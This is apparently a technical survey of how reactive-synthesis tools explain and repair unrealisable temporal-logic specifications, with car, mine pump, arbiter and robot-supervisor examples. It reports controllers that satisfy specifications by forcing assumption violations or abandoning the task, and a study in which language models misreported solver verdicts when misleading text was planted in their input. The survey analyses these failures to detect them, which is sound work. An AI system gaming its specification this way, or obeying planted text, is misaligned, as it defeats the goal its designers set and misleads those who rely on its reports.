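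Pressburger and colleagues next made the wind an input of up to 30 knots in either direction, with the ground speed equal to the air speed plus the wind. They expected the requirements to be unrealisable, because a 30-knot tailwind would keep the ground speed above 20 knots even at an air speed of zero. The tool reported that they were realisable. In an example run, the air speed was negative because the aircraft was flying backwards to cancel the wind. The real aircraft can fly backwards only slowly, for small corrections while landing.

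After the researchers ruled out negative air speeds, the requirements were unrealisable even with 16 steps. They then lowered the assumed maximum wind to 20 knots, and 13 steps were enough: 12 to bring the air speed to zero and one to switch. With this assumption, the requirements no longer guarantee a landing in stronger wind. The researchers also generated a monitor, a small program that warns the pilot in a flight simulator when the wind exceeds the limit.

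Another failure came from declaring hover control an input. The aircraft can switch to rotors alone only when hover control is on, so the environment could win by never turning it on. The researchers fixed this by making hover control an output. But they also say that the pilot may be the one who turns it on. In that case, the specification now relies on the pilot to do so at the right moment, and an explicit assumption would have made this easier to see.

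The analysis was also useful when it found no failing state. One early version was realisable, but in an example run the aircraft went straight from flying on its wings at 120 knots to hanging from its rotors. The requirements specified when each mode had to change, but did not require it to stay the same otherwise. A missing guarantee gives the system more freedom, so the omission can never create a failing state. To find such omissions, a designer has to look at runs that the specification allows. FRET's developers added a feature that prints these runs, using the set of good states that the checker computes for its proof.

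### Deriving assumptions from a counterstrategy

If the designer suspects a missing assumption, a tool can suggest candidates. It looks for an assumption that the counterstrategy violates, so that the environment can no longer win in that way. In 2011, Li and colleagues did this with templates, formulas with gaps that the designer writes and the tool fills with input variables. Alur, Moarref and Topcu removed the need for templates in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their method works as follows:

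1. Compute a counterstrategy and draw it as a graph of states.
2. Find statements about these states that are true in every run of the counterstrategy.
3. Replace each state with the values that the inputs have there, using only the inputs that the designer has selected.
4. Negate each statement to get a candidate assumption, and discard candidates that contradict the existing assumptions.
5. Add a candidate and check the specification again. If it is still unrealisable, repeat the process with the new counterstrategy, up to a limit on the number of rounds.

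The method looks for three kinds of statement, whose negations all have a form that GR(1) accepts:

| True in every run of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption |
|---|---|
| ◇ψ: ψ happens at some point | □¬ψ: ψ never happens |
| ◇□ψ: from some point on, ψ always holds | □◇¬ψ: ψ is false infinitely often |
| ◇(ψ₁ ∧ ○ψ₂): at some point, ψ₁ holds and ψ₂ follows | □(ψ₁ → ○¬ψ₂): ψ₂ never follows ψ₁ |

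An assumption that rules out the counterstrategy can still leave the specification unrealisable, as the car that starts at (5,0) shows. In every run of its counterstrategy, the environment at some point plays x = 1 and b = 1 together, so the obstacle comes closer while another vehicle is close behind. The obvious assumption to add is that x and b are never both 1, but the environment can then win with b = 1 alone. With a vehicle always close behind, the car can never slow down, and it runs out of room even though the obstacle stays put. At speed 1 it passes through (4,1), (3,1) and (2,1) to (1,1), where it has no permitted speed, and going faster makes it fail sooner. The assumption only delays the environment's win from three steps to five.

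A second round can produce the assumption that b is never 1, meaning that no vehicle is ever close behind. This makes the specification realisable, but only because R2 then never applies. Deleting R2 would have been more honest, since a reader of the repaired specification could think that the car obeys R2 in traffic.

A much weaker restriction on the environment would not work. The environment can win even if a vehicle comes close only once in the whole run, and never while the obstacle is moving closer. It first plays x = 1 at (4,1) with no vehicle behind. The car then either speeds up to the dead end (1,2) or reaches (2,1), directly or after stopping at (3,0). At (2,1) the vehicle appears, which forces the car to (1,1). The vehicle then leaves, but the obstacle comes closer and the car cannot brake hard enough.

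Alur and colleagues tested their method on a bus arbiter after deleting the assumption that the device answering a request is ready infinitely often. The method recovered that assumption from a counterstrategy with five states. It also suggested an alternative assumption, that one of the devices never requests the bus after the first step. Either assumption makes the specification realisable, but the second does so by ruling out requests that the arbiter is meant to handle.

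For a lift that must keep visiting all three floors, and may go up only when someone has pressed a button, the tool again suggested two assumptions, either that someone presses a button infinitely often or that every step without a call is followed by a step with one. The second is false whenever two steps in a row pass without a call, as they would in a quiet building. Alur and colleagues prefer the first. They generally look for the weakest assumption of a given form, because a weaker assumption rules out fewer situations. A method by Chatterjee and colleagues finds an even less restrictive assumption, but expresses it as an automaton, which may have no equivalent formula and can be hard to understand.

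Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, use interpolants instead of relying on the designer to choose inputs. When two formulas contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from one, contradicts the other and mentions only variables that both contain, so it can serve as a short explanation of the contradiction. Their tool uses interpolants to generate assumptions that directly target an unrealisable core. They report that these assumptions are weaker than those produced by the methods they compared it with.

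These tools test only whether an assumption makes the specification realisable, not whether it is true, and a false assumption can make it realisable as well as a true one. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel warn that designers may also write assumptions mainly to get a controller rather than to describe the environment it will work in.

### Assumptions that the system can break

Even a true assumption can cause problems if the system can make it false. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) states the usual rule that the system can win either by meeting its guarantees or by making the environment violate an assumption.

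The specification in which the car starts at (2,0) and must be moving infinitely often is unrealisable, because the environment can win by keeping x = 0 at every step. A tool that negates this behaviour would suggest assuming that x = 1 infinitely often. This assumption makes the specification realisable, and the car wins by standing still for ever. The obstacle may come closer only while the car is moving, so if the car never moves, x is never 1. The environment then violates its assumption, and the car no longer has to move.

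Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel discuss a repair with the same weakness. Their arbiter may not send grants while the bus is locked, and the repair assumes that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter sends a grant. They count this as preserving every guarantee. But suppose the environment moves first and keeps the bus locked forever while a request is open. If the arbiter sends no grant, the request goes unanswered and the arbiter loses. It can win only by sending a grant while the bus is locked, which breaks the assumption. Their other suggestion, assuming that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, avoids this problem because the arbiter cannot influence the lock.

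The strict reading of GR(1) prevents some of these wins. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains that, under this reading, the system may not break a safety guarantee merely because it can force the environment to violate an assumption later. But the strict reading does not prevent the parked car's win, because the car keeps all its safety guarantees and misses only its goal.

Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found that the problem is common. Their tool shows how the system can force the environment to violate its assumptions, and finds a minimal set of assumptions that makes this possible. Two other papers change the synthesis itself. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) excludes every strategy that wins by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics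 for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, by Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, also synthesises controllers that avoid such wins, and adds quick tests that detect the problem. Under a rule like this, the car at (2,0) could not win by parking, and its specification would be unrealisable again. A designer who has just added an assumption should run one of these quick tests before trusting the new verdict.

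### Weakening the guarantees

The designer can also weaken the system's guarantees instead of assuming more about the environment. The simplest way is to delete guarantees until the rest are realisable, but this often gives up too much. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show this with the mine pump, whose specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If the sensors report both, the assumption is false and must be dropped. The rule that the pump must run when the water is high then conflicts with the rule that it must be off when methane is present. Deleting the methane rule produces a controller that runs the pump all the time, while deleting the flooding rule produces one that never runs it.

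Adding a condition to one rule works much better: the pump must run if the water is high and there is no methane. The methane rule stays unchanged. The controller gives up pumping only when the two rules conflict.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel wrote a program that searches for changes of this kind. It can make a requirement apply in fewer situations, allow more responses to it, or turn an immediate response into an eventual one. It first weakens the assumptions just enough to fit what the sensors have reported. If the specification is then unrealisable, it takes finite runs from counterstrategies and weakens the guarantees until they permit those runs.

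On five small specifications, the program always found a result that the program's designers rank above every result of plain deletion. In two of them, an arbiter and a traffic example, deletion would have removed a guarantee, while the program kept every guarantee by weakening only an assumption. For the mine pump, the paper's abstract also says that every guarantee was preserved, but its discussion says that the best results had to weaken one. The two original rules indeed cannot both hold at a step with high water and methane.

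The ranking favours strong guarantees and, contrary to Alur and colleagues, strong assumptions. It favours strong assumptions so that one unexpected event does not make the designer abandon everything else known about the environment, but a stronger assumption is more likely to fail again.

The search is also slow. For the mine pump, the program went through 809 unrealisable and 3,762 realisable specifications to arrive at one. Its designers therefore recommend preparing repairs in advance for failures engineers can foresee.

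Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues automatically repaired the specification of a learned agent's shield while the system was running. When a checker detects a violated assumption, the agent pauses and a program weakens the assumptions and, if necessary, the guarantees. The tool then synthesises a new shield. In the mine pump experiment, high water and methane never occurred together during training but could do so afterwards.

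| Controller | Success in training | Success afterwards | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned agent, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learned agent, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield kept nearly all the reward of the fixed one and always met the repaired guarantees. It did not meet the original guarantees, which no shield could have met. When both hazards occurred, the fixed shield had no safe action, so it let the agent's choice through.

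The experiment also needed a new assumption. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues wanted the pump to clear high water eventually, but methane could have kept it off forever, so they assumed that the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row. This may be reasonable for a ventilated mine, but the realisability check can only show that the goal depends on some such assumption.

In a second experiment, an agent played the submarine game Seaquest. The shield was built on the assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and weakened only the goals of reaching divers at depths that had become too dangerous. The original shield failed in the test, while the adaptive one kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every run. The agent's average score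 was 59 with the adaptive shield and 76 with a shield built in advance from the repaired specification. With only five training runs for each, that difference could be due to chance. Two methods that train an agent to respect limits without a shield were equally safe but scored only about 20.

### Repairs for the car

The same choices are open to the car's designer. The table gives the result of each repair for a car that starts at (5,0).

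| Change to the specification | Realisable? | Losing states, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 13 |
| Assume that x and b are never both 1 | no | 13 |
| Assume that b is never 1 | yes | 4 |
| R3: a stationary car with room must drive off eventually, not at once | no | 13 |
| R2 applies only at gaps of 3 or more | no | 11 |
| R2 applies only at gaps of 4 or more | yes | 6 |
| Delete R2 | yes | 4 |

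Giving the car more time to drive off doesn't help. It can now wait at (5,0) for any number of steps, but it must eventually move, and (4,1) is as dangerous later as it was at the first step. The specification now fails because the car can't reach its goal, rather than because it has no safe action.

Limiting R2 to gaps of 3 or more lets the car brake at (2,1), but the environment can still win through (3,1), as it could when the exception covered only (2,1). If R2 is limited to gaps of 4 or more, the car can drive to (4,1), keep its speed there if it has to, and brake at the next step, so it always has room to stop.

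Six losing states remain: (1,1) and all five states with speed 2. The controller must avoid them, and it can do so by never choosing speed 2 and never moving into the last cell before the obstacle. Only three of the six, (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), are reachable from (5,0).

Deleting R2 would make two more states winning, (4,2) and (5,2), but a car that starts at (5,0) can never reach either. Deletion would therefore not help this car, and it would remove the protection against braking in front of a close vehicle at a gap of 4. Before adopting the repair, the designer has to decide whether the car may brake in front of such a vehicle at a gap of 3. That depends on the risk of a collision from behind, which the model leaves out.

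## Whether the explanation is true of the real system

When a tool marks (5,0) as losing, its proof applies to a model with fifteen states and three rules. Real cars also travel at speeds between 1 and 2, and real obstacles keep moving between steps. Whether the explanation holds on the road depends on how accurate the model is, which a realisability check does not test.

### A safe water level that looks losing

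A grid of cells, such as the one Brorholt and colleagues used for the bouncing ball, can make safe states look losing, because the same action has to be safe from every point in a cell.

In an invented example, a pump must keep a water level at or above 0 cm and below 12 cm. At each step it either raises or lowers the level by 6 cm. The pump can keep the level within these limits forever by raising it when it is below 6 cm and lowering it otherwise, so every permitted level is winning.

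Suppose a tool divides the range into three cells of 4 cm. In the middle cell, from 4 to 8, raising the water can take the level from 7 to 13, and lowering it can take the level from 4 to −2. No single action is safe for the whole cell, so the tool removes it. In the bottom cell the pump must raise the water, which can take the level from 1 to 7. In the top cell the pump must lower the water, which can take the level from 11 to 5. Both 7 and 5 are in the removed middle cell, so the tool also removes the bottom and top cells and reports that no shield exists.

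Two cells of 6 cm would have been enough, because the boundary between them is at the level where the pump has to change its action. Six cells also work but three fail, so a finer grid is not always better.

The false alarm arises because the environment on the three-cell grid has a move that the real environment lacks. It can in effect wait until the pump has acted and then decide where in the middle cell the water had been, at 7 cm if the pump raised it or at 4 cm if the pump lowered it. A designer can see this by replaying the explanation from one actual level. From 5 cm, the pump raises the water to 11 cm, lowers it to 5 cm again, and never fails.

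The opposite error cannot occur if the tool counts every possible move between cells, because a shield for the grid is then also a shield for the continuous system.

### A collision between two steps

Other approximations hide losing states. Suppose a cart that cannot brake rolls at 6 metres per second towards a closed crossing, which occupies the track from 4 to 5 metres ahead. A model that checks the cart's position every half second records it at 0, 3 and 6 metres. None of these positions is on the crossing, so a tool would report that the cart's initial state is safe. If the model checked every tenth of a second, it would also record the cart at 4.2 and 4.8 metres, both on the crossing. Alternatively, the designer can add a variable that records any violation since the last check.

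Simulating from only a few points in each cell, as Uppaal Coshy does, can also hide failures. If the tool tried only the lowest level in each of the three water cells, it would find moves from 0 to 6, from 4 to 10 and from 8 to 2, and would classify all three cells as safe. Its shield would then let the pump raise the water anywhere in the middle cell, although pumping from 7 cm causes an overflow. With a second sample near the top of each cell, all three would be losing again.

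The limits of the grid can also affect what the shield forbids. In the bouncing-ball model of Brorholt and colleagues, a fast ball can leave the grid's range of heights and speeds. The user can classify leaving the range as safe or unsafe, or have the tool classify it by sampling states outside the range. For the ball, the samples include some unsafe states that may never occur, so the tool classifies leaving the range as unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting the ball when it is already fast. A designer could easily mistake this ban for a fact about the ball, when it comes from the size of the grid.

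The table shows which mistakes each approximation can cause on its own.

| Approximation | Can make a safe state look losing | Can hide a losing state |
|---|---|---|
| Cells, with every possible move between them | yes | no |
| Moves found only by simulating from sample points | no | yes |
| Checks at fixed times, if the controller acts only at those times | no | yes |
| Leaving the grid counts as unsafe | yes | no |
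| Leaving the grid counts as safe | no | yes |
| A variable left out and fixed at one value | yes | yes |

An approximation that only gives the environment extra moves, or only takes moves away from the system, can report a failure that the real system does not have, but it cannot miss a real one. For example, a model might require an output to be an integer when the real device accepts any number. An approximation that only takes moves away from the environment can miss a real failure, but any failure it reports is real. Uppaal Coshy combines cells with sampling, so both of its verdicts need to be checked against the original system.

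### Realisable, but not what the designer meant

A missing guarantee never creates a failing state, so a specification that requires too little passes the realisability check without a warning.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah illustrate this with an arbiter for an always accessible resource that two processes share. The arbiter must eventually answer each process's requests with a grant, and it must never let both processes hold grants at the same time. A controller that keeps granting the resource to each process in turn forever meets these requirements while ignoring every request.

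To rule this out, they suggest replacing □(r1 → ◇g1) with □(r1 ↔ ◇g1), and likewise for the second process. But this change makes the specification unrealisable. If process 1 makes no request at the first step, the new formula forbids g1 from then on, but a request at the second step requires it. A better repair would be a guarantee that permits g1 only while process 1 has an open request.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah also describe skeletons, which are drawings of a controller with a question mark wherever the specification allows either value of an output. The question marks show the designer which behaviour comes from the tool rather than the specification, such as serving process 1 first when both processes send requests at once.

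### Supervisors that stop trying

The car at (2,0) meets its original specification by standing still. A controller can also keep acting but abandon its task, as Conner and colleagues found when they synthesised robot supervisors. They studied a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that brings butter and bread to a dining table, and a quadcopter that flies through gates. The supervisor starts one capability at a time, such as moving or grasping.

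If every attempt may fail, no supervisor can guarantee that the butter arrives. One remedy is to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Let a be true when the supervisor starts a move, and let c be true when the move completes. The first version of the assumption was □◇(a → ○c).

This assumption is too weak for the delivery task. After each failed move, the supervisor has to write a log entry. During that step a is false, so the formula inside □◇ is true even if no move ever succeeds. The environment can therefore satisfy the assumption while making every move fail, so the specification is unrealisable. A counterstrategy would correctly show the robot repeatedly failing to move, but the designer might add another assumption without noticing that an existing one was supposed to prevent this.

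The second version adds a flag p, which becomes true when the supervisor starts a move and stays true until a move completes. The assumption is now □◇(p → ○c), and the log entries no longer satisfy it. The specification becomes realisable, but the supervisor has a way to cheat:

1. It starts a move, which fails, so p stays true.
2. It never starts another move, so no move can complete.
3. The assumption is now false, and the supervisor no longer has to deliver anything.

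In one synthesised strategy, the supervisor can end up in a loop where it keeps trying to place an item and never moves the robot again.

Conner and colleagues synthesised this version of the delivery task 44 times, using two encodings and 22 orders of declaring the variables. All 44 strategies contained a trap, a loop from which the supervisor could never reach its goal. The same fault appeared when they added doors to the task, and in the quadcopter. The coffee maker and the river puzzle used the same kind of assumption, but their strategies had no traps.

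In a test on the delivery task, trying to repair this by adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying while p is true did not change the strategy. Once the supervisor has made the assumption false, it no longer has to meet the new guarantee either.

The version that Conner and colleagues recommend assumes nothing about success. It requires that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or some capability fails. This version produced executable supervisors for every task under both encodings, but it guarantees less than a designer might think. The robot must reach its goal if failures eventually stop, but if they recur forever, it can meet the specification without ever delivering anything.

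The choice of encoding affected how long synthesis took but did not create or remove the traps. One encoding uses a separate Boolean variable for each capability, and the other gives each capability a number. For the delivery task with doors, establishing realisability took about seven hours with the Boolean encoding and about four minutes with the numbered one, in one run each. For the river puzzle, the Boolean encoding was faster on average.

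### Auditing the finished controller

Conner and colleagues therefore audit each strategy before turning it into a program. The auditor treats the strategy as a graph. It first checks for states with no next step and for breaches of the rule that each started capability reports exactly one outcome. It then checks for loops from which no path leads to a loop containing the goal. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The auditor comes with a proof that a completed audit finds every defect of these kinds.

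A strategy that passes the audit may still fail to reach its goal, because the auditor checks only that a path to the goal exists, and a run may loop for ever without taking it. The result also depends on the choice of goal. For the quadcopter, the audit accepts either "finished" or "failed", so a strategy whose flights always end in an abort would pass.

Before synthesis begins, the researchers also check whether the system can make its own assumptions false. Every trap they found was in a specification that this check had flagged, but the check also flagged specifications that produced good supervisors. In the delivery task, one cause of the warning was an assumption that the robot never carries two items. The check leaves out the supervisor's own rules, including the one against grasping a second item, so it included runs in which the robot grasped one. Rewriting the assumption to restrict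 the next state instead of the current one removed the warning without changing any strategy. For five of the seven specifications they tested, the warning was due only to how the assumption was written.

These checks all concern the abstract strategy and assume, for example, that a motion planner reports failure when it fails. To test the remaining steps, the researchers forced failures in simulation and flew the real quadcopter more than a dozen times. In several flights the position tracking dropped out, and the supervisor logged the failure and landed the drone as intended. The researchers did not systematically count the outcomes, so the flights show that the recovery can work but not how reliably.

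### Requirements translated by language models

An explanation can also be wrong because the formula does not match the requirement the engineer wrote. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses language models small enough to run locally to translate English requirements into LTL. A solver then checks whether the formulas are satisfiable together. If they are not, it returns a conflicting subset to the engineer and the model, and the model tries to correct its translation.

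One test used three conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The tool translated them correctly and found the conflict. When the second requirement was reworded as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as □¬request, meaning that nobody ever makes a request. The solver still correctly reported a conflict, but the explanation wrongly placed it between the second and third requirements alone. An engineer who relied on that explanation would have overlooked the first requirement.

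For two other wordings, including "requests are never granted", one version of the tool translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A run then has to satisfy only one formula, so the conflict disappears.

Even with a perfect translation, the solver would miss some unrealisable specifications because it tests only satisfiability. For example, the specification of the arbiter whose resource can stay locked for ever is satisfiable, so the solver would accept it even though it is unrealisable.

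Some sentences also have several reasonable translations. Andresel and colleagues note that "every request is followed by a grant" may mean a grant at the same step, at the next step or at any later one. For an arbiter that may serve only one process at a time, the first reading is unrealisable because both processes can ask at once, but the last is realisable. An engineer whose specification is found unrealisable should therefore check the translation before changing the requirement.

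The best configuration translated 78.6% of 70 test requirements correctly. If errors were independent, it would get every requirement in a ten-line specification right about 9% of the time. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably make fewer errors.

### Solver results retold by language models

A model may also put the solver's result back into English. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open models a solver's correct verdict on whether a small formula was satisfiable and asked them to report it. With neutral prompts, four models never changed the verdict, and Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. The models were much less reliable when someone had planted misleading text in their input. Huang and Deng conclude that the program should print the verdict itself instead of leaving this to the model.

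These results cover only yes-or-no answers. Describing a counterstrategy is harder, because the description must preserve which inputs depend on which earlier outputs. If a model dropped that dependence, it would turn the counterstrategy into a fixed input sequence, and some controllers could meet the specification against that sequence. Huang and Deng did not test descriptions of counterstrategies. Until someone does, it seems sensible to print the solver's own trace and list of requirements beside the model's summary.

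### Evidence from users

A limited search found no study that measured whether these explanations help people repair unrealisable specifications faster or better. The closest evidence comes from *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023), which involved automotive engineers at Bosch. The tool in that study explains why the contracts of a system's components do not together imply the contract of the whole system. This is a different check from realisability, because those contracts may all be realisable.

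In a first survey, 41 engineers reported difficulty with formal notation, with finding inconsistent specifications and with interpreting the output of verification tools. A second study compared the opinions of 13 participants, all familiar with formal methods, on a model checker's raw output and on an explanation that names the faulty components, highlights the inconsistent parts of the requirements and marks the important states and variables in the trace. Most participants found that the explanation gave them a better and quicker understanding.

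This is encouraging, but the study had no control group. Everyone answered the questions about the explanation after those about the raw output, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The comparison also relied on participants' own judgement of how well they understood, and people can feel that they understand a failure and still choose a bad repair.

In a direct test, researchers would give two randomly chosen groups the same unrealisable specifications, preferably with faults from real projects, and show the explanations to only one group. How quickly participants reached a realisable specification would be a poor measure of success, because the fastest repair is often to delete a requirement. A participant could finish the car example in seconds by deleting R2. The researchers would also have to judge whether each repaired specification still described the system its designer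 wanted.
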